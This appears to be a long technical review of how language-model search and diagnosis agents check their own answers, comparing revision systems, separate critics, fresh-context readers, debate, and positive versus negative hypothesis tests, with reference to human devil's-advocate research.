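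A model then reads all the evidence and returns KEEP or REVISE, a short answer, and one supporting snippet. The program checks any revision against fixed rules and rejects it if, for example, it has no supporting snippet, it answers a date question without a date, or its answer shares too few words with the snippet. If the revision is rejected or the model's output is malformed, the program keeps the draft answer.

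In one example, the question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The draft answer was Collin Roesler. The second round of searches found a list of winners that included Annick Bricaud for 2018, and the system corrected its answer to Bricaud.

SimpleQA, the main benchmark, has 4,326 questions, each with a single indisputable answer. Compared with the same pipeline limited to one search and no revision, CounterRefine raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. These gains of 4.0 and 5.8 points are smaller than the 10 and 14 points measured in an earlier trial on only 100 questions.

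With Claude, 180 changes turned a wrong answer into a right one and 8 did the opposite, a repair rate of about 11% and a harm rate of about 0.3%. Some repairs only made the answer more precise. For example, the system changed "1940s" to "1942" when asked what year a politician joined the Muslim League.

Most of the harmful changes came from confusing closely related facts. One question was who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India in 1977. The draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, but the second search found evidence about the government behind the appointment, and the system changed its answer to the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Rules that check for shared words cannot catch these mistakes, because a snippet can contain the new answer and still be about a different relation.

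Despite its name, the system never explicitly searches for counter-evidence. A search for the Jerlov Award question plus "Collin Roesler", the draft answer, could also be used to confirm that answer. It can still refute the draft if it retrieves a list of winners that gives a different name. But including the answer in the query may also retrieve pages that mention it in some other connection. The retrievers that Avigad and colleagues tested were already biased towards such pages when the query contained no answer.

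It is also unclear whether putting the draft in the query causes the improvement. Huang and Deng compared versions of the system on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several passages. Without the second stage, the system got 70.0% exactly right with Claude and 68.0% with GPT-5. The full system got 76.0% and 71.7%, but so did a version that reused only the original question in its second search. Simply asking the model to reconsider gave 74.7% with Claude and 72.0% with GPT-5.

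This was a poor test of the queries, however, because a second search could find little new, whatever its wording. In this version of HotpotQA, each question comes with its own small set of paragraphs, and the first search could already keep up to ten of them. Huang and Deng did not run the comparison on SimpleQA, where the system searched the web. There CounterRefine could collect 15 to 20 snippets before removing duplicates, compared with five for the baseline, so the gain may come from having more evidence of any kind.

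### How hard to attack and how easily to revise

FVA-RAG searches on the assumption that the draft is wrong, and a single contradicting passage is enough to trigger a revision. CounterRefine uses neutral queries and accepts a revision only if it passes both a model's judgement and the fixed rules. FVA-RAG revised 24% to 29% of its drafts, while CounterRefine changed 5.6% of its answers.

The benchmarks are too different for these figures to show which design is better. A strict gate protects right answers but also blocks some corrections, and CounterRefine failed to correct nearly nine in ten of its wrong drafts. Whether a looser gate helps depends partly on how many drafts are wrong. A system could also combine refuting queries with a strict gate, but neither paper tests this.

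*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent test, though it cites CounterRefine without rerunning it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, first answered 25,870 questions from memory. It was then given five passages retrieved for each question and told to keep its draft unless the evidence clearly supported a different answer.

Across three retrieval methods, the repair rate was 18% to 26% and the harm rate was 6% to 7%. This harm rate is about twenty times CounterRefine's, but CounterRefine used much stronger models, started from drafts that already drew on search results, and checked each revision against fixed rules.

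Better retrieval increased repairs but did little to prevent harm. Adding a step that reordered one method's search results raised repairs from 10.6% to 13.4% of all drafts, but lowered harms only from 3.3% to 3.1%. In one harmful case, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The model changed the answer to Anne of Cleves because the top passage also mentioned her, even though that passage confirmed the draft.

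Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the question, draft and passages, whether a revision would help. Revising only when it predicted a benefit raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points over always revising, but still allowed 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions.

They did better by having the model write a fresh answer from the passages without seeing the draft, and then choosing between that answer and the draft. This beat choosing between the draft and its revision by about 2 points for Llama and at least 4 points for another small model, OLMo 3 7B. Offering the revision as a third choice gave no significant improvement. FVA-RAG and CounterRefine both use the new evidence to revise a draft, so each needs to be compared with a fresh answer written from the same evidence.

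### Looking for refutations during a longer search

FVA-RAG and CounterRefine both wait for a complete draft answer. In a long search, an early mistake can steer many later queries before a draft exists. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for refutations at intervals during the search. One agent, the Searcher, gathers evidence and proposes candidate answers. At each checkpoint, a second agent, the Falsifier, searches for evidence against a candidate.

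The Falsifier reports a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", along with the conditions the candidate fails, those still unchecked, and queries to try next. The Searcher drops rejected candidates and turns the unchecked conditions into new searches. "Uncertain" is a useful addition because FVA-RAG's threshold doesn't distinguish a draft that nobody could check from one that passed a thorough check.

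In one run, the Searcher had settled on Alibaba as the company a question described. The Falsifier found that Alibaba didn't match the question on the year it was listed, the background of its chief financial officer or the date of an appointment. The Searcher switched to another company, VNET, checked the remaining conditions and got the right answer. When a question has several conditions, each one can be used to test the draft answer. The Falsifier only needs facts such as when Alibaba was listed and who ran its finances, not a page arguing that the answer isn't Alibaba.

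Without special training, adding the Falsifier raised a small model's average score on five search benchmarks from 51.8 to 55.5. More than half of that gain came from WideSearch, where the task is to collect many facts, so the agent has no single hypothesis to refute. On BrowseComp, where many candidates fit only some of the conditions, the score rose from 32.7 to 39.0. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, it fell from 65.0 to 62.1.

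A larger model's WideSearch score rose from 17.5 to 67.2 with the Falsifier. The smaller model scored 53.9 without it, so the larger model's low baseline suggests that something else had gone wrong in the ordinary setup.

Training made a bigger difference. Dou and colleagues first fine-tuned the small model on successful searches that included attempts at refutation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers and useful intermediate steps, such as ruling out an unsupported candidate. The average score rose to 64.7, with improvements on all five benchmarks. When they removed the Falsifier, the average dropped to 52.8, close to the score of the untrained model working alone.

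That is the clearest evidence so far that searching for refutations can account for a large part of a system's performance. The size of the effect is less certain because, if the Searcher had learned to rely on the Falsifier's reports, it would perform worse without them than if it had never had them.

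## The case for giving the opposition to a separate critic

In Dou and colleagues' system, the Falsifier is a separate agent from the Searcher, whose candidates it attacks. The argument for separating them is that whoever formed a hypothesis is badly placed to attack it. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may already have explained away the findings that don't fit, and a search agent often rereads its earlier conclusions before each decision. A critic without that history may notice evidence that the first reasoner overlooks.

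### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to make the case against candidates for sainthood, and companies later adopted the idea for their own decisions. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks dissent loses its effect when it is assigned. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments.

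In the first, groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the experimenters could script everything a participant read from the others. Every participant favoured an award below $150,000 on a scale that ran past $525,000. On the first ballot, they learned that two others agreed. The fourth member either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or made the same arguments after the experimenter asked for a devil's advocate.

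Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter weighed both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth concludes that devil's advocacy seems to do the reverse of what people want from it. But she reports comparing these people only with those who faced a sincere dissenter. To show that a devil's advocate entrenches people, she would need to compare them with the groups that heard no dissent.

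Assigning someone to play devil's advocate can remove the benefit of dissent, even when listeners know that she believes her argument. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, had groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who followed the same script in every group. She was either sincere or a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown to the group, known to be the opposite of her argument, or known to match it. Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter then proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they cannot persuade an actor to change position.

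Her essay gives no effect sizes, and neither experiment used a task with a right answer. Another experiment is closer to a search agent's problem because it measured which information people looked for. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three already favoured the same option, and in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search.

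Devil's advocacy still did some good. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) conclude that it reduces biased search in groups, though less than real disagreement does. Roberto (2012) reports that groups with an assigned devil's advocate performed much better than groups without one. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk write that earlier research had found that groups performed better with devil's advocacy than when they relied on expert advice without any conflict. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative. Most of these results are compatible with Nemeth's, because they compare an assigned critic with no critic, whereas she compares an assigned critic with a sincere dissenter.

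Roberto adds that in his other research, devil's advocates did better when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ones. Dou and colleagues' Falsifier suggests new searches as well as rejecting candidates.

A language model prompted to object is an assigned devil's advocate. Nemeth's explanation may not apply to it, since that explanation depends on listeners knowing that the critic is acting, and a developer can pass on an objection without saying where it came from. The finding about real disagreement is more useful because it suggests a different design, in which several agents reach their own conclusions before they see each other's, though they have to be capable of disagreeing. Schulz-Hardt, Frey and Lüthgens found that the more members of a group had chosen the same option before the discussion, the more strongly the group preferred information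 supporting it. Several copies of one model, given the same prompt and documents, could easily all choose the same option.

### Three degrees of separation

The least separate critic is the same model in a second role. The model proposes a hypothesis, then writes objections to it as a critic, usually with its earlier reasoning still in context. This is close to ordinary self-critique, although the role may prompt objections that a general request to review the answer would not.

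A developer can instead send the material to the same model in a fresh context, meaning a new call that includes only what the developer passes on. The model still has the same knowledge and habits from training, but the developer can leave out the first call's reasoning.

Using a different model as the critic gives the most separation, because its gaps in knowledge may differ from the proposer's. In Ravishankara's FVA-RAG, for example, GPT-4o writes the draft and a smaller model checks the new passages for contradictions. A second model might catch a mistake that two calls to the first would both make, but a weak one could raise more false objections. The systems discussed below each use a single model to propose and criticise, so we can't tell from them whether a different critic model would do better.

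### Evidence-Inference Reconstruction

The most detailed results concern a fresh context. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) describes a system, EIR, that separates finding the evidence from answering the question. The agent starts with a question and the titles of the available paragraphs. It opens one paragraph at a time, keeping one list of what it still needs to find out and another of what it has concluded. The program copies every sentence the agent reads into a store that the agent can cite but not alter.

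The search ends when the agent submits an answer or has used its six reads. The program discards any submitted answer and makes a new call to the same model, which receives only the question q and the stored sentences E:

final answer = f(q, E)

This call never receives the searcher's lists, reasoning or proposed answer. It is more a fresh reader than a critic, because nobody asks it to argue against anything.

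In a run that Diehl and Lim recorded as an illustration, the task was to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The paragraphs listed Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as her sister, so the answer was Mary. The searcher read both facts but proposed a wrong answer, while the fresh call got it right.

They tested EIR with two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows the average score across both models and all three benchmarks. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

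| Method | How it reaches its answer | Average score | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The searcher answers | 47.9 | 3.2 |
| Agentic SSR | Separate calls check the searcher's reasoning before each action | 47.5 | 35.3 |
| Reflexion | The searcher starts again up to four times, with notes on its failures | 58.6 | 12.4 |
| EIR | A fresh call answers from the sentences the searcher read | 66.9 | 4.8 |
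| Full Pool | One call answers from every available paragraph, with no search | 65.6 | 1.0 |

Agentic SSR is the closest of these to a critic. One call splits the reasoning behind each proposed action into three steps, and three further calls judge each step. It used about eleven times as many calls as Direct but left the average score unchanged, with losses for Haiku roughly cancelling gains for GPT-4.1 Mini. One reason may be that an objection takes effect only if the judges agree on a correction as well as on the fault. On the last turn of the Humphrey question, all three judges rejected the searcher's account of the facts, but their proposed corrections didn't agree closely enough for the objection to take effect, and the agent submitted the name of an unrelated woman.

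Reflexion relied on a program with access to the right answer to signal when it should stop, which is help no real user could give. On the Humphrey question, it still named his mother as his aunt in all five attempts, even though it wrote notes about checking the family relationships more.

These comparisons are between whole systems that search differently. Diehl and Lim provide a better test of the fresh call in a version where the agent had to search 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs. They compared the searcher's submitted answer with the answer the fresh call gave from the same evidence. In 909 runs with GPT-4.1 Mini, the fresh call changed 254 answers from wrong to exactly right and 33 from exactly right to wrong. In 409 runs with Haiku, the figures were 55 and 20. Some of these changes may be improvements in wording, since an answer had to match the reference almost exactly to count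 as right.

The fresh final call didn't have the searcher's reasoning, but it did have every sentence collected, whereas the searcher chose each action from only the latest paragraph and its own lists. The gain might therefore come from having all the evidence at once. Full Pool's score also suggests this, because a single call with all the paragraphs and no searcher did almost as well as EIR. Giving the final call both the evidence and the searcher's reasoning would help separate the two explanations, but Diehl and Lim don't report such a test.

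Kashani Motlagh and colleagues found that a fresh answer was more useful than a revised draft, which gives some independent support for withholding the first answer. In both cases, the first opinion does not influence the second, so the developer gets something closer to the sincere dissenter than to the devil's advocate.

### What a fresh reader cannot recover

A fresh call cannot use evidence that the searcher never found. In the invented outage, it might reject the upgrade as the cause, but it could not identify the load balancer as the cause if the searcher never opened its record. The searcher's bias can still affect the answer because the searcher chooses what to read.

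Diehl and Lim measured how much missing evidence affected EIR's answers. Of its 6,000 answers on the three benchmarks, 2,758 did not exactly match the reference, and in 1,248 of those cases the searcher had missed at least one necessary paragraph. When the researchers supplied the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, 335 of the 1,248 answers became exactly right. Repeating the call with the old evidence corrected only 17. Most of the 1,248 answers stayed wrong even with the full evidence, so missing paragraphs were not the only problem.

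They then let a model decide, for every question, whether to read up to two more paragraphs before answering again, with no information about which answers were wrong. The extra reading corrected 211 answers and made 83 correct ones wrong, a repair rate of about 8% and a harm rate of about 2.6%, and it used 37% more calls. The model requested more evidence on nearly half of the questions, including 1,260 that EIR had already answered correctly.

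### Debate and the pull towards agreement

EIR's final call never exchanges messages with the searcher, so the searcher cannot persuade it to change its answer. In a multi-agent debate, agents read one another's arguments and revise their answers, often until they agree. This can correct a wrong answer, but it can also lead an agent to abandon a right one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MAVEN* that flawed reasoning can win by majority agreement and that the resulting consensus hides the error.

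Shapira and colleagues found that models defer more to apparently credible sources than to users, which suggests why this could happen. If a model treats a fellow agent's confident argument as such a source, a critic's mistaken objection could be as persuasive as a sound one. Their experiments did not involve debates, so this is only a possible explanation.

Debate also does not always improve the answer. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) describes DxChain, a diagnostic agent whose last stage is an "Angel-Devil" debate. On 1,000 cases of heart disease with GPT-4.1 Mini, the basic version got 74.1% of the main diagnoses right. Building a full profile of the patient first raised this to 75.4%, and adding a navigation stage raised it to 86.7%. With the debate added, it was 86.3%, a net loss of four cases. This loss is too small to show that the debate did harm, and larger numbers of corrections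 and new mistakes could have nearly cancelled out. Two measures of how closely the agent's text matched the reference rose by about 3 and 1.4 points.

Yao and colleagues' own system, MAVEN, also did better on explanations than on answers. A Skeptic questions the draft, a Responder defends it, a Researcher checks the disputed claims, and a Judge accepts the draft, sends it back or orders a new plan. All four roles use the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The Researcher relies only on what the model learned in training, so the debate adds no outside evidence. GPT-4o rated MAVEN's explanations above those of the other systems on most measures, and five doctoral students who compared a sample of explanations also preferred MAVEN's. But other systems gave more correct answers on all four benchmarks.

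When the researchers allowed only one round of this process instead of up to three, accuracy fell by 3 points on two benchmarks and by 5.3 points on a third. Each benchmark had 300 questions, so 3 points is nine questions. This test measures the value of repeating the whole process, not the value of having a Skeptic. When the researchers instead removed the agents that make quick, independent guesses before the planning starts, accuracy on the same benchmarks fell by 2.3 to 4.7 points, nearly as much as without the repeated rounds. These agents don't criticise anything, but the planner looks for contradictions among their guesses.

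### MAI-DxO and Dr. Challenger

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a prominent example of an agent with a built-in critic. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient and must ask questions or order tests to learn more. Another model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. The task therefore tests how well the system searches for evidence, since it never sees the result of a test it doesn't order.

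MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that would distinguish between them, Dr. Stewardship objects to wasteful spending, and Dr. Checklist looks for errors and inconsistencies. Dr. Challenger is told to play devil's advocate by pointing out contradictory evidence and proposing tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.

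OpenAI's o3 model with a short, plain prompt was 78.6% accurate, and the tests cost an average of $7,850 per case. The five-doctor panel cut the average cost to $4,735 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, though the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Accuracy improved more for weaker models, and the average gain across all models was 11 percentage points.

None of this can be credited to Dr. Challenger, because Nori and colleagues don't test a version of MAI-DxO that removes the Challenger and keeps the other four doctors. The five versions they compare differ in whether the panel may order tests, whether it has a budget, and whether several panels work in parallel. The comparison with the plain prompt changes everything at once, including the ranked list of diagnoses and the instructions on choosing tests.

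The researchers' evidence for the role comes from reading selected cases in which the panel and the plain model disagreed. They report that the panel often looked for disconfirming evidence and changed course, while the plain model seemed to stick to its first impression. They attribute this to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger together.

In the one case described in detail, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The plain model fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility that the patient had been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and the final cost was $795. Dr. Hypothesis helped by suggesting another explanation early, before there was a leading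 diagnosis for anyone to attack.

In the version with several panels, each panel works through the case independently, and a further panel chooses the best diagnosis. This version reached 85.5% with o3, 3.6 points more than a single panel. That gain is slightly larger than the 3.3 points that the first panel added to the plain model. Independent conclusions may have helped, as they did in the human groups, but the panels together also ordered more tests, at an average cost of $7,184.

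Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference material, according to the Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026). The report adds that much of the improvement in the study's own data came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel structure improved diagnosis further.

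## The case that disconfirming tests are not always the right tests

Microsoft's Dr. Challenger has to propose tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Like most disconfirmation steps, it is based on the idea that an agent learns most by trying to prove itself wrong. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, accept disconfirmation as a goal but argue that it doesn't determine which test to run. "Seek disconfirmation" may mean running negative tests, which examine cases that should not fit the hypothesis, or it may mean testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, which are often cases that should fit it.

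### When each kind of test can refute a guess

A player of Wason's 2-4-6 puzzle might guess that each number is 2 more than the one before. Whether a positive or a negative test can refute this guess depends on how it overlaps with the true rule. Klayman and Ha distinguish five cases.

| The guess is... | Example of a true rule | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
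| too narrow | increasing numbers | none | 2-4-7 gets a yes |
| too broad | consecutive even numbers | 1-3-5 gets a no | none |
| partly overlapping | three even numbers | 1-3-5 gets a no | 4-6-2 gets a yes |
| entirely separate | decreasing numbers | 6-8-10 gets a no | 9-5-1 gets a yes |
| correct | each number is 2 more than the one before | none | none |

Wason's puzzle belongs in the first row, where only negative tests help. Wason deliberately chose the triple 2-4-6, an unusually regular example of a very general rule, so that people would guess rules much narrower than the correct one.

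If the rule were "consecutive even numbers", the same player would need the opposite advice. Any triple that doesn't go up by 2 also breaks this rule, so every negative test would get the expected "no". Only a positive test with odd numbers could expose the mistake. The fourth row can't occur in Wason's puzzle, because 2-4-6 fits both the guess and the rule. In the last row the guess is right, so if an agent is told to find a refutation, any it finds will be false.

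### Choosing a test without knowing the answer

A real investigator doesn't know which row applies. Klayman and Ha show that a rough idea of how common the target is can still settle the choice. Suppose the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as there really are, and call that share of all cases p. Then

(chance that a positive test refutes) / (chance that a negative test refutes) = (1 − p) / p.

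Suppose the online shop in the invented outage makes 1,000 changes a year, and ten of them cause outages. An engineer thinks that database upgrades are what cause outages. Ten of the changes were upgrades, and four of those caused outages. A positive test, which looks at an upgrade, has a 6 in 10 chance of finding a harmless one. A negative test, which looks at some other change, has a 6 in 990 chance of finding one that caused an outage. Here p is 0.01, and the positive test is 99 times as likely to show that the engineer's rule is wrong.

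Klayman and Ha think that in most real investigations, testing cases that fit the hypothesis is more likely to expose an error than testing cases that don't, because people usually study rare things, such as a disease. Triples that fit the rule in Wason's puzzle are also uncommon, since only about a sixth of all triples increase. But the reasoning fails there because the guess is far too narrow: triples that go up by 2 are a tiny fraction of those that increase.

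The choice between positive and negative tests also depends on which mistake matters more. Positive tests find cases that the hypothesis wrongly includes, and negative tests find cases it wrongly leaves out. An employer who is most worried about hiring incompetent people should check the applicants it judged competent. A doctor who is most worried about missing a dangerous infection should recheck the patients whose results showed no infection.

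Search agents more often investigate a single event or claim than a general rule. The nearest case in Klayman and Ha's review concerns interviewers testing whether someone was an extrovert. They tended to pick questions like "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", which psychologists had taken as a sign of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha argue that this question is poor because introverts answer it in much the same way as extroverts, not because it asks about extrovert behaviour. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test, of the hypothesis that someone is an introvert, and it works because the two groups answer it differently.

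### What a search is worth

The value of a search depends on how differently it would turn out if the hypothesis were false. Suppose an agent is 70% confident in a hypothesis and first looks for support. Almost any popular claim has a page somewhere that supports it, so the search succeeds with probability 0.9 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the agent should still be 70% confident afterwards.

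Next it looks for a refutation. Suppose this search succeeds with probability 0.1 if the hypothesis is true, since some refutations are mistaken, and 0.6 if it is false. Then

chance of finding a refutation = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25

confidence after finding one = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

confidence after finding none = 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The agent starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty and ends with 0.69 on average, so the search removes about 0.19 bits, while the search for support removed none.

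Three times out of four, the search for a refutation finds none and makes the agent more confident. Klayman and Ha prove that the two outcomes always contribute equally to the expected change in belief. Here a refutation lowers confidence by 0.42 a quarter of the time, and its absence raises confidence by 0.14 the rest of the time, which comes to 0.105 each. Their general formula is

expected change in belief = 2 × prior × (z − e),

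where z is the chance, given what the agent now believes, that the test will count against the hypothesis, and e is the chance that it would do so even if the hypothesis were true. In the example this is 2 × 0.7 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.21.

Searching for support can still be useful. If support turned up with probability 0.9 when the hypothesis was true but only 0.3 when it was false, that search would be worth 0.26 bits, more than the search for a refutation.

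A language model told to object can write a plausible objection to almost any claim, right or wrong. In the formula, z then equals e, and the fact that the model objected carries no information. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, tells a story about a chemist with the same problem, who explains to a class why a chemical bond is longer in one compound than in another. When a student points out that the bond is actually shorter, the chemist explains that just as easily.

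Suppose a critic objects to 95% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones. If an agent is 70% confident in its answer, an objection should lower its confidence only to 69%. An agent that backs down further than that will throw away right answers along with wrong ones. The lack of an objection is more informative and should raise confidence to 92%, but it will happen less than 4% of the time. A developer can measure the critic's objection rates by running it on drafts already known to be right or wrong.

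The content of an objection can still be useful if the agent can check it. If the objection is "You haven't explained why the database answered at normal speed all day," the agent can look at a chart of the database's response times, which has its own likelihood ratio. The agent should treat the objection as a suggestion for a test and not count it as evidence until it has run the test.

### The reply from FalsifyBench

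In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) accept Klayman and Ha's logic but find that language models often fail because they run too few negative tests. They replaced Wason's numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about the original puzzle. The model sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and has to discover the hidden category, here "animal". On each turn, it either states its current hypothesis and tests three new items, or guesses the category. It has 20 turns, and a wrong guess doesn't end the game.

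A separate call to the same model tells the player whether all three items fit and whether a guess is right. Twelve models played 100 games each. The categories came from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of meanings.

In one game the starting items were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. GPT-5.2-Chat first guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong. It then tried a heart, a kidney and a lung, which all fitted, and broadened its guess to the right answer, "body part".

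GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75% of its games, and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. The best model without a reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Small reasoning models did badly, with GPT-5-Nano at 12%. Of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, 27% were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without a reasoning mode. Across the twelve models, those that ran a higher share of positive tests tended to win less often (a rank correlation of −0.78).

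The pattern also held within models. Positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50% in those it lost. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between the language models and for referee mistakes. They estimated that a typical language model would win about 88% of its games if it made no positive tests and about 10% if it made only positive tests.

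These results depend heavily on the choice of rules. Bertolazzi and colleagues always drew the three starting items from a subcategory of the answer, such as vertebrates when the answer was "animal". This pushes players towards guesses that are too narrow, the only kind that positive tests can never refute. They had GPT-5-Mini classify every test, and almost every model's hypothesis was too narrow more than half the time. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that negative tests are better everywhere. They chose the design because scientists have often found that an accepted theory was a special case of a broader one, as Newton's mechanics is of relativity.

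A fair test of the general claim would need games in which players tend to guess too broadly. If the answer were "vertebrate" and the starting items were a crow, a salmon and a frog, many players would guess "animal". A positive test that included a beetle would refute that guess, while negative tests with rocks and chairs would teach the player nothing. Bertolazzi and colleagues ran no such games. They do point out that *Failing to Falsify*, whose number puzzle gave the main evidence for instructing models to test against their guesses, didn't track how each guess related to the true rule.

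A search agent's guess may also be simply false, rather than too narrow or too broad. "The upgrade caused the outage" is one such guess, and a positive test, such as the search for slow queries, can refute it.

FalsifyBench also shows failures that more negative tests wouldn't fix. In one game the answer was "artifact", and the starting items were three electrical parts. GPT-5.2-Chat ran 14 tests, nine of them classified as negative, and still lost. Its tests showed that chairs, desks and sofas fitted and that rocks and trees did not, yet it never guessed "man-made objects". It used several turns to test how many syllables the words had and which letters they contained.

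In the artifact game, GPT-5.2-Chat lacked a better hypothesis to test. At one point it tested "chair, car, computer" under the hypothesis that every word contained the letter "o". The items fitted the category, which should have refuted the hypothesis, since "chair" and "car" have no "o". GPT-5.2-Chat counted all three words as containing an "o" and submitted the guess. It produced at least one hypothesis about spelling or word form in 92% of the games it lost.

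### Several hypotheses at once

The main alternative to the disconfirmation step is to keep several hypotheses and choose tests that distinguish between them. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* notes that even Wason's puzzle doesn't strictly require a disconfirmation strategy. A player with two ideas about the rule can refute one while trying to confirm the other, as can happen in the Dual-Goal version.

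The geologist T. C. Chamberlin recommended this approach in the 1890s. He thought that people who propose a single explanation become attached to it, as parents do to a child, and force the facts to fit it. Considering several explanations keeps them from becoming too attached to one. Platt combined this idea with Francis Bacon's emphasis on ruling out explanations. In Platt's method, a scientist lists the possible explanations, designs an experiment in which each possible result would rule out at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with those that remain.

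One of Platt's examples is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists wanted to know whether the bonds around the ring alternated between two types or were all equivalent. Alternating bonds would give five versions of benzene with two hydrogen atoms replaced, and equivalent bonds would give three. There are three. The two theories predicted different numbers, so it makes little difference which one the chemist set out to refute.

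Platt credited strong inference with the rapid progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics. According to *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, critics objected that he idealised those fields and got some of the history and philosophy wrong. He picked successful sciences and described how they worked, which can't show that the method caused their success.

In the invented outage, an agent might list three possible causes: the database upgrade, a surge of visitors, and a fault in how requests are routed to the servers. It could look up how many requests each of the twelve servers received. A surge would produce high numbers on every server, a routing fault would produce very uneven numbers, and the upgrade would produce nothing unusual. This one query tests all three causes, and the agent doesn't have to choose which one to argue against.

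Tests that split the whole list of hypotheses also tend to give more information than tests of the favourite alone. With eight equally likely hypotheses, checking only whether the favourite is right gives 0.54 bits on average, while a test that eliminates half the list whatever the result gives 1 bit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan chemistry experiments, instructs agents to avoid experiments that separate only the top one or two candidates and leave the others indistinguishable.

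### The Blicket experiment

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, tested the idea with the blicket machine from developmental psychology. In each game, two of the objects were blickets. Under one rule, either blicket turned on the machine's light, and under the other, both had to be on the machine. The agent could add or remove one object at a time, up to 32 times, and then had to say which objects were blickets. Eight objects and two possible rules give 512 hypotheses.

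A simple program that always chose the most informative next move found the answer every time, usually in about 13 to 15 moves. The language models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did much worse, especially when the machine needed both blickets. Under that rule, GPT-4o eliminated 92.4% of the wrong hypotheses on average. DeepSeek-R1 eliminated 87.5%, about the same as an agent making random moves (87.7%), and typically had around 65 hypotheses left at the end. Results varied a lot from game to game, and these models are now old.

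The models seemed to favour the idea that a single blicket was enough to turn on the light. In one game, objects 1 to 7 were added to the machine one at a time, and the light came on with object 7. The light went off when object 7 was removed and came on again when the object was put back. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that 7 was a blicket and 5 was not, but the machine needed both. Removing and replacing object 7 could not reveal this, because object 5 was on the machine throughout. Testing object 7 by itself would have shown that it was not enough.

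GX-Chen and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was more closely correlated with how much information it gained from its moves (rank correlation 0.76) than with how many different combinations it tried (0.33). They also gave the models the results of the simple program's moves. Under the two-blicket rule, every model then answered better than it had with results from GPT-4o's moves, which is good evidence that poor tests were part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, so most models also had trouble interpreting the results of good tests.

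In their remedy, the model writes a varied list of hypotheses as short computer programs. Each program predicts whether the light will be on for any set of objects. The system tests every program against all the observations so far and discards any that get one wrong. The model sees the surviving hypotheses and chooses a move to disprove some of them. If none survive, it writes more. It sees both the surviving and the discarded hypotheses when it gives its final answer.

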